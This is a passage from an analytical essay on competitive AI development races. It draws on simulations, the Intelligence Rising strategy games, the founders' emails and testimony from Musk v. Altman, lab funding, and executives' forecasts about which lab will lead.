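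The original simulation let every developer compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed developers in networks where most had only a few competitors and a small number had many. Unsafe behavior became much less common. They infer that regulators might be able to change the whole industry's behavior by influencing a few well-connected developers. This somewhat supports the idea that a prominent careful lab could improve its rivals' behavior, but the result comes from a simulated population whose members copy whoever earns more.

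### Why private risk is different from a shared catastrophe

The setback in the experiment affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AGI catastrophe would harm everyone. This difference matters for the strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis found best in the 90% group, which is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race. That player loses the prize but never faces the setback, and the risk is so high that losing is better than winning. A lab that finished second to a reckless rival would still be harmed if the rival's AGI caused a catastrophe.

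People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or they might give up on caution because it could not protect them from a rival's disaster. The second response resembles Tan's model, in which neither player gains safety by waiting. Han and colleagues found that their simulation gave similar results when a disaster also harmed the other competitors. But the simulated players copy profitable strategies and do not feel guilt or fear, so their results can't settle how people would behave.

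### AI models as players

Researchers can run many more races with AI models than with people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes races in which two to five language models choose between slow, safe development and faster development that might lose them the final reward. The study covers seven model versions and compares their moves with published data on human players.

The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating their expected payoffs. Supplying correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could change a model's later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. The models also differed greatly in how they responded to their rivals and to their position in the race, but average rates of unsafe choices did not show these differences.

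In the study, people's play was more varied than the models' "extreme policies". A simulated race between language models could therefore look more predictable than a race between human executives. Its outcome might also depend on which model the researchers picked or how they worded the task.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Simulation games give players many more options than Safe and Unsafe. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among different technologies and can take up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty, hiring a rival's researchers or launching a cyberattack. It can keep its research or actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team builds the most advanced kind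 of AI in the game, which includes AGI, another roll determines whether the system is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Four were for groups from AI companies, seven were for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, and many of the rest were for students and trainees. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

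When teams made their research public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important, but often put off safety research until they were close to the most advanced AI. Several teams often reached that level on the same final turn. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it finishing. In many games, teams also stole each other's models or research secrets, so a company could lose its lead just before the end.

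In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, but defections were common. According to the 2024 preprint of the study, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found this notable because many of the players already knew about the dangers. Games often went better when teams paused before anyone had built AGI and used the time to check that their AI was safe.

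These observations suggest that people who understand the danger may still race once they are responsible for a team that could lose. They also show ways a race can go wrong that a two-player experiment leaves out, such as theft, secret research and attacks on the leader. But they are weak evidence of how often any of this would happen in reality, because the study gives no exact count for most of the patterns.

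The records were also incomplete, because facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, the three facilitators each reviewed their own forms and wrote down the patterns they remembered. They then grouped their answers in a discussion led by a fourth author, who had not run any games. The facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their recollections were not independent.

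The rules encouraged some of the behavior. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have prompted some players to consider cheating. The game also had a final turn, after which nobody could punish a team that broke an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies restrain themselves because a rival can respond later, so a known ending would make restraint harder to sustain.

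Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions, because they also helped design the game and wrote about it afterward. The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The study also leaves out games played under newer rules, introduced in 2023, that gave players a structured choice of policies for governing AI.

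In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. This often helped but did not guarantee a good outcome, and the best results usually required governments to cooperate. A company's own caution might therefore not be enough, so it would have reason to seek agreements with others.

Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, and the companies as less responsible than either. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. But many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and even American players struggled to switch between presidents of different parties. The players' choices are better evidence of how educated Westerners imagine a Chinese government would use a lead than of how it would use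 one.

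## Letters and testimony: labs founded to counter other labs

The players in *Intelligence Rising* imagined running an AI company, while the founders of real ones wrote letters about why they started them. Many of those letters became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026. The founders did not expect outsiders to read the letters, so they are better evidence of motive than a press release. They are not neutral, though, because the founders were usually trying to persuade each other of something, and both sides in the lawsuit published the passages that helped them.

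### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the released emails, has the same wording as Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a separate transcription of the court document. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up pay if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

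In his email to Musk, Altman did not explain why Google would be a bad winner, and he may not have needed to. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI essentially came about because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Because Altman was writing to a very rich man whose help he wanted, the email is good evidence of which argument he expected to persuade Musk, but weaker evidence of how firmly he believed it.

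A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Safety would be a "first-class requirement", and five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new lab was under way. Musk agreed to all of it. So the founders had also considered regulation as a way to reduce the risk, but chose to start the lab first.

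Their early theory was about balance. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This differs from the argument for a careful leader, who lowers the risk by being ahead. A balance works only if nobody is far ahead, and most of the mathematical models treat that kind of close race as dangerous.

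In January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the published email raised a related objection, telling Musk that OpenAI's plan to give away its research was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever's answer addressed the danger of handing the methods to someone unscrupulous, but not the danger that one more lab would make the others hurry.

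On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk that Google's lab DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new lab. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding employee's $175,000 salary. Sutskever testified that Google had offered him as much as $6 million a year to stay, according to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to raise the offers again. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

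That same week he told his colleagues that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This may be sensible for most businesses, but in a race to build dangerous technology it can lead to a needless rush, like the American missile buildup of the late 1950s.

### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated that July that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results each year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. His memo was a plan to take the lead, not only to catch up, whereas sixteen months earlier Brockman had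 described a world of roughly equal developers.

The founders also worried about China as a rival. When Musk read that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path in which the nonprofit would become a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at an unknown date, a government project.

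They then had to decide who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, and Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, reported that he sounded firm about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI (2024) quoted him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The full email, which appears later in the same post, continues "but this will change quickly" and describes a board of sixteen on which Musk would have about a quarter of the influence. The shortened quotation makes his demand look more absolute than it was, though his intentions are still unclear.

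On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship and reminded Musk of his fear of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it made no sense to respond to that fear by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The transcriptions by OpenAI and Internal Tech Emails match in this passage, though they differ in a few words elsewhere in the letter.

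Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any person who worked there. Their objection is serious and applies to all the labs, since staff can restrain a founder by threatening to quit only while the lab still needs them.

The two men did not fully trust Altman either. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions. Musk answered within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit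 structure.

### Musk turns to Tesla

Four months later, on 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without drastic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. According to OpenAI's summary of this email, he predicted that the lab would fail unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. In the email itself, he named two possible ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and added that both might happen at once.

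An email from early February, which OpenAI (2024) published in March 2024, shows the push for Tesla more clearly. Musk forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and called it exactly right. Even with Tesla's money, he wrote, "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small. It just isn't zero". He left OpenAI later that month, and by December he gave it no chance of mattering without a dramatic change.

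Brockman's answer to the January email is the most careful statement about racing in the founders' correspondence. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He wanted more effort on safety, and he thought OpenAI could keep other developers honest by example. In the same email he proposed building custom chips and a massive data center, and growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nobody had solved it by 2021 or by 2026.

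Why Musk left OpenAI was a central dispute at the trial. Quartz reported Altman's testimony that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, not over a principle. An email from Musk to Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, supports this. According to TechYes' *Gabe newell kojima musk v altman* (2026), Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI competing with Google and had decided to try through Tesla. Musk described gradually losing trust in Altman and coming to believe by late 2022 that the founders were betraying their promise, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026). The letters from 2018 fit Altman's version better, but principle may still have played a part, since Musk had demanded only months earlier that OpenAI stay a nonprofit or lose his money.

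### Microsoft's motive

Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with computing since 2016, when Altman sent Musk draft terms under which OpenAI would pay $10 million for $60 million worth. Microsoft's executives were doubtful about going further. In 2018 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, feared that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", TechCentral.ie reported. Scott also wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its plans. In an email that GeekWire quoted when he testified about it, he wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

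Fifteen months later, Scott had changed his mind about the technology. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an exchange made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, he told Nadella and Bill Gates that dismissing the AI labs while they competed at game-playing stunts "was a mistake". He got "very, very worried" when he looked at the gap between Google and Microsoft in training large models.

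His example was BERT, Google's language model. Microsoft's engineers knew the design, but they needed about six months to train a copy because their computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months when they started, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and start on something bigger. Models like BERT had added ten percentage points to a measure of how well Google Search answered questions. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a very good explanation of why he wanted "to do this".

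Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Confino (2024) says the email ultimately kick-started Microsoft's AI investment. In the unredacted passages, Scott expresses an ordinary commercial fear of falling behind a competitor. He worries about search results and Gmail's auto-complete, and never about what Google would do with AGI. Most of the four pages are still blacked out, so he may have raised other concerns. Nadella also described the investments at the trial as commercial rather than charitable.

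The same fear arose when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nadella worried that Altman or members of his team would join a rival such as Google or start a competing company, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella testimony sharpens focus on Microsoft role* (2026). GeekWire reported that he also objected to two candidates for OpenAI's new board because of their ties to Google and Amazon. OpenAI's founders had set out to keep AGI away from one large company, but eight years later the head of another, Microsoft, had a say in who would oversee them.

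### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

The next labs founded to counter others opposed OpenAI at least as much as Google. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and build your own.

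Anthropic argued for working at the frontier in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It said safety researchers need large models to study because some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company accepted that this work could speed up the race. It said it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun releasing it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This approach is close to the policy Karnofsky recommends for a careful lab.

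More recently, in its document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic described its position as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Altman also assumed in 2015 that powerful AI was coming regardless, but OpenAI's founders mainly promised to spread the power around, while Anthropic promises greater care.

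Musk started another AI lab, xAI, in 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google's dominance. By 2023 it was one, because ChatGPT had made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world. But Musk no longer trusted it, and complained that it had become a profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft. In March he and the other signatories of an open letter asked every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for six months. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI that same month. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would create a third option beside Google and OpenAI, although he was starting late.

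Someone who wanted every lab to stop, but expected none to, could consistently call for a pause and start a new lab. A newcomer would also gain from a pause, because it could catch up while its rivals stood still. The public record doesn't show which consideration mattered more to Musk. xAI also relied on OpenAI, the lab it opposed. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk at the trial whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he called this a general practice among AI companies and then said "Partly".

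Sutskever helped the board dismiss Altman in 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that pressure to ship products would not rush their safety work. They also promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Their plan removes the pressure to compete for customers, but they still have a reason to hurry because a rival could build superintelligence first.

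### What the jury decided

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. Both leading witnesses defended themselves with the counterweight idea. Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had cared more about winning the race against Google than about the nonprofit.

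Altman testified two weeks later. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports his testimony that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI. He recalled that when they asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, Musk said he had not thought about it and suggested that his children might inherit it. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". The September 2017 letter supports his general claim about control, but the story about the children rests on his memory of a conversation nearly nine years earlier. He told it at a trial in which Musk was seeking Altman's removal and up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit.

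On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. His three claims could cover only harm suffered after certain cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors decided that any harm he had suffered came before those dates. Their finding was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the claims.

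The jury therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's lawyers presented the verdict as a judgement on an invented grievance, while Musk called it a technicality and promised to appeal. Under either description, the verdict is not evidence about whether OpenAI kept to its mission. It has even less to do with the danger of the race, because the judge had ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The trial did give outsiders sworn testimony and documents they would not otherwise have seen.

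### How the belief moved money

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. In November 2015, Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide, but gave less than $45 million. Other donors gave more than $90 million, so the nonprofit received only about an eighth of the announced amount.

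| Lab | Money | Who paid | Stated reason for the lab or deal | What the funders could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a nonprofit, from 2015 | About $135 million | Musk and other donors | Google should not be first | No shares |
| OpenAI, 2019–2023 | $13 billion | Microsoft | Catching up with Google | Better products, a large cloud customer and a stake worth $228 billion by May 2026 |
| Anthropic, to early 2025 | About $11 billion from two companies | Amazon ($8 billion) and Google (about $3 billion) | Safety-focused developers should be at the frontier | Cloud and chip sales, and a stake |
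| xAI, 2024 | $12 billion in two rounds | Outside investors | A third option beside Google and OpenAI | A stake |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | $1 billion | Venture capital firms | Safety work free of commercial pressure | A stake |

Donations motivated by distrust of Google paid for OpenAI's first staff and first results, which made it worth a commercial investor's attention. The large sums came from companies with something to sell, including Microsoft's $13 billion, which was nearly a hundred times what the donors gave.

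Google and Amazon have commercial reasons to fund Anthropic, a competitor, whether or not they believe it is more careful than other labs. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, which both companies rent out. Anthropic spends much of its money on their data centres and chips, so part of each investment returns to the investor as revenue, and the investor keeps its shares. Amazon, which had no leading model of its own, also got one to offer cloud customers who might otherwise have gone to Microsoft for OpenAI's. Google's stake gives it a share of the gains if Anthropic overtakes Gemini.

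OpenAI's founding story had little bearing on its business dealings. Altman and Musk started the lab so that Google would not be first to build AGI, but it became a Google customer. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft".

A commercial interest doesn't make a founder's stated motive false. Altman could want to keep AGI from Google and also want to run an important company. The two motives usually lead to the same action, so the record rarely shows which one was behind it. They are easier to tell apart when acting on the counterweight argument would require someone to give up money or control. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but they refused to give him control, even though they thought their chances were best with him. That is fairly good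 evidence that they meant what they wrote about dictatorship. Musk, faced with the same choice, would not keep funding a counterweight to Google on the terms he was offered. That suggests he wanted control as well, although by then he also believed that this counterweight would fail.

### Founders who stopped trusting each other

Each of these labs began with people who distrusted the leader at the time, and several of the founders soon distrusted each other. Altman and Musk distrusted Google. By 2017, Sutskever and Brockman feared what Musk would do with AGI and had doubts about Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* traces this history through emails from that year. The Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI, and Musk came to see it as a threat. Sutskever, who had defended OpenAI against Musk in 2017, later gathered evidence of what he called Altman's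 pattern of deception and testified about it in 2026.

In 2015, Google was the company people worried about. By the end of 2024, it had four more competitors, all founded by people who said they were worried about AGI. Under nearly all the mathematical models, the extra labs would have made the race more dangerous, and in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, the founders' distrust adds to the danger by itself.

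The founders of OpenAI could answer that they wanted to stop one company from controlling AGI alone, and that five rival labs are a success by that measure. But the result is mixed even on limiting power. The co-founders refused Musk majority control of OpenAI in 2017, but he later built xAI and now has 82% of the votes in the company that owns it.

The quarrels also bear on the argument for a careful leader, which assumes that people can tell which labs are careful. Sutskever, Brockman, Musk and Altman had worked together for nearly two years, with far better information than any outsider, and they still misjudged each other or changed their minds. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring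 story about who should govern AI. Some of the accusations come from competitors who profit from making them, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote down their doubts in 2017, while they still hoped to work with Musk and Altman.

This history is biased because it covers only founders. It leaves out people who distrusted a lab and went into government, research or journalism instead of starting a competitor, so it can't establish that distrust usually leads to a new lab. Still, these cases show that founding one is tempting for a talented researcher because investors will fund it, former colleagues will join, and the founder gets to decide how careful to be.

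### Would the race have happened anyway?

The labs reply that the race would have happened without them, so their only choice was whether to take part. This argument is strongest as a claim that somebody would eventually have tried to build AGI. Google and Facebook were already far outspending OpenAI when it began. Most of the field's main recent breakthroughs that Brockman listed in 2018 came from Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Nvidia. Google trained BERT without OpenAI's help.

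But a lab can be right that AGI was coming and still have brought it closer, or turned one company's project into a race. In his 2015 email, Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI, but not how many companies would race to build it or how fast they would move. The entry inequality depends on both, and nobody in the released letters tried to estimate either.

The evidence on this point in the letters and testimony counts against the labs. Musk thought in 2018 that Google would soon have no serious competitor. Scott thought in 2019 that Microsoft was years behind. Nadella testified that Microsoft invested in OpenAI when "no one else was willing" to. If all three were right, then without OpenAI and Microsoft's investment in it, Google might have kept a lead of several years. Google could have chosen to use that time for safety work, but it would also have had AGI to itself, which Altman and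 Musk were trying to prevent.

All three men had reasons to exaggerate. Musk was pressing for a bigger budget or a move to Tesla, Scott was arguing for spending money, and Nadella was defending an investment in court. Without OpenAI, someone else might also have done similar work. Microsoft needed large models to compete with Google and could have backed another group or trained its own models, though more slowly. The researchers who joined OpenAI would have worked elsewhere, and Google was publishing much of what it learned.

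The reply that the race would go on anyway also became more accurate as more people acted on it. Musk could say this with good reason when he founded xAI in 2023, but he had helped start the race eight years earlier. Anthropic's founders were in a similar position, since several of them had built the models that made OpenAI a leading lab. Each later founder probably added less harm by joining than the first had, because others were already racing.

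The founders' letters record what people feared and did, but they cannot show what Google would have done without a competitor. Google's internal records from 2015 to 2022 would be better evidence. They could show whether its managers moved up a release or cut short a test because of OpenAI, and whether they had been planning to go just as fast before OpenAI existed.

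## Who executives expect to win, and how long leads have lasted

A founder who starts a lab as a counterweight is predicting who would win without it. In 2015, Altman and Musk expected that to be Google. The argument for a careful leader also assumes that a careful lab can get ahead and will stay ahead long enough to spend the time on safety. Several executives' predictions about who will lead are now old enough to check, and test results for released models give some idea of how long leads have lasted.

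### The forecasts and how they turned out

Musk made all but one of the forecasts in this table, so it is mostly a record of one man's judgement.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Interest at the time | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2018 | OpenAI has a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change | Planned a competitor at Tesla | OpenAI changed, raised billions and caught up |
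| Altman | October 2020 | OpenAI can't match DeepMind without many billions of dollars | Needed investors | OpenAI got the money and caught up |
| Musk | August 2025 | Google is the likeliest leader | Ran a competitor | Right for some months, until Anthropic passed Google |
| Musk | September 2025 | Anthropic was never going to win | Ran a competitor | Musk withdrew it in July 2026 |
| Musk | March 2026 | xAI will match its rivals in 2026, then leap far ahead | Preparing to sell shares | Close on one index in August, behind in November |
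| Musk | April 2026 | xAI will probably not be first to AGI | Suing OpenAI | Undecided |
| Musk | August 2026 | Grok 4.7 will beat every current model | Ran a listed company | Wrong, by Musk's own later ranking |
| Musk | September 2026 | SpaceX could lead in about six months | Ran a listed company | Due in March 2027 |
| Musk | November 2026 | Grok 5 should pass Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months | Ran a listed company | Due by February 2027 |

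Musk gave his estimate of zero in an email of 26 December 2018. He added that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis", meaning Hassabis, according to The Tech Emails Files, an archive of trial exhibits. OpenAI says he also told it that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately". By October 2020 Altman had come to nearly the same view, writing that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails. Both forecasts applied only if OpenAI did not get billions of dollars. It got $13 billion from Microsoft, so neither forecast was tested.

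Musk's pessimism was probably sincere, even though it suited his plans for Tesla. In 2016, more than a year before he left OpenAI, he emailed associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he was worried OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" with DeepMind. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported the email in The Verge's live coverage of the trial.

Elon Musk's later forecasts relied heavily on computing power. In August 2025 he said Google had the "highest probability of being the leader" because it had the most computing power and data (Çıtak, 2025, *Musk calls Google top contender in AI race*). A month later he said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". By July 2026 he was calling Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and admitting he had been "clearly wrong" (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

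xAI's own experience suggests that chips alone don't decide who leads. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly used less than half its capacity during 2025, as IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* notes. xAI had chips to spare that year and still fell behind in the next one.

Even so, his forecast of 24 September 2026 again relies on hardware. He expected SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 in two to three months, and wrote that it could reach "pole position" in about six if its pace of improvement held. He argued that SpaceX can bring large amounts of computing power online faster than others, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

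Those two dates together imply a speed. Suppose SpaceX improves at a steady rate s and its rivals at a steady rate r, and SpaceX needs g months to reach the level its rivals have now. It draws level with them after six months if

6s = gs + 6r,

which gives s/r = 6/(6 − g). If g is two months, the ratio is 1.5, and if g is three months, it is 2. SpaceX would have to improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the leaders for half a year just to draw level.

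Seven weeks later, on 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which SpaceX had not yet released, was "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic rates as comparable to Fable 5.1 on most work. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. The predicted date for reaching roughly the same level had therefore slipped by about seven weeks. Passing a model is harder than equalling it, which may account for some of the delay. The leaders were also improving their models, and Anthropic had introduced Fable 5.2 the day before.

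Musk's August forecast failed more clearly. When SpaceX released Grok 4.6, he said that Grok 4.7 would follow in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Grok 4.7 took about six weeks, and shortly before its release Musk expected it only to equal Claude Opus 5.0. He thought Grok 4.9 would probably be the first Grok model in the same class as Fable, which was already available in August.

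### What a forecast does for the person making it

A forecast can help an executive win a lawsuit, sell shares or hire researchers, and each of these may call for a different prediction.

On 29 April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI was one of several companies working toward AGI and would probably not be the first to get there. It helped his case to sound like a weak competitor, because the jury might have suspected him of using the lawsuit to damage a rival. OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on how far he had played down the competition between xAI and OpenAI.

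The testimony is still better evidence of what he believed than his posts are, because lying under oath is a crime and the answer did not help a company that was about to sell shares. His testimony and public statements differ most over Tesla. On 4 March he had posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* reports that he said no under oath when asked if Tesla had concrete plans to pursue it. Lopatto and Robertson report that he also said Tesla would probably achieve AGI in the long term but was not working on it now. His testimony is therefore compatible with the post, although few readers of the post would have guessed that Tesla was not working on AGI.

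If Musk's testimony was right, the case for xAI as a safer winner is weaker, because a lab with a small chance of winning can make its rivals only very slightly less careful and still satisfy the entry inequality. xAI would have to do most of its good by influencing other labs.

Quartz reported that Altman used Musk's old estimate of zero against him at the trial, saying it was "burned into my memory" and citing it to support his own account of why Musk left OpenAI.

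NDTV cautioned that Musk, Altman and Amodei were all preparing to list their companies and might have been trying to appeal to investors when they talked about AI's progress. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported an analyst's estimate that AI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's $2 trillion value, or about $1.4 trillion, even though Grok was less widely adopted than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. A large part of that sum depends on Grok catching up. In May, after SpaceX revealed in its prospectus that Anthropic would rent its data centres, Musk asked people to "see where things stand 3 years from now" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

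Investors seem to have barely reacted to his September forecast. SpaceX's shares rose 0.2% overnight after he made it. If AI still made up 71% of the company's value and the forecast caused the whole rise, investors valued the AI business only about 0.3% more highly. They may have already expected SpaceX to improve, or they may have remembered that he had broken his June promise to release a completely new model every month for the rest of the year.

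In August, Musk told the public and his staff very different things. He publicly declared Grok 4.6 first in intelligence, speed and cost, according to Terzo (2026) in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*. That same month, he temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report relayed by IBTimes UK. He also had a motive for the private message, because he was threatening to dismiss anyone who wasted chips. But in November Mike Nicolls, who runs SpaceX's AI division, also told employees that the company was falling behind Anthropic.

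Musk had a commercial reason to praise Anthropic in July, since Anthropic was already paying SpaceX for computing and would provide about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. His praise is still believable, because it hurt his own product, Grok, and independent tests supported it. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked three Anthropic models highest, followed by Grok 4.5.

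Researchers have a reason to prefer a lab that expects to win. In March, Musk said that xAI "was not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. A researcher, Devendra Chaplot, announced he was joining "to build superintelligence", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. A lab that has just admitted it wasn't built right can offer newcomers little except the prospect of doing better, though one recruit doesn't prove that Musk's forecast of overtaking rivals helped xAI hire.

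These forecasts could also make the race more dangerous if rivals believe them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a 60% chance of disaster. If a false boast persuades the leader that its lead is only 0.1, the leader halves its precautions and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

### How far ahead the leaders have been

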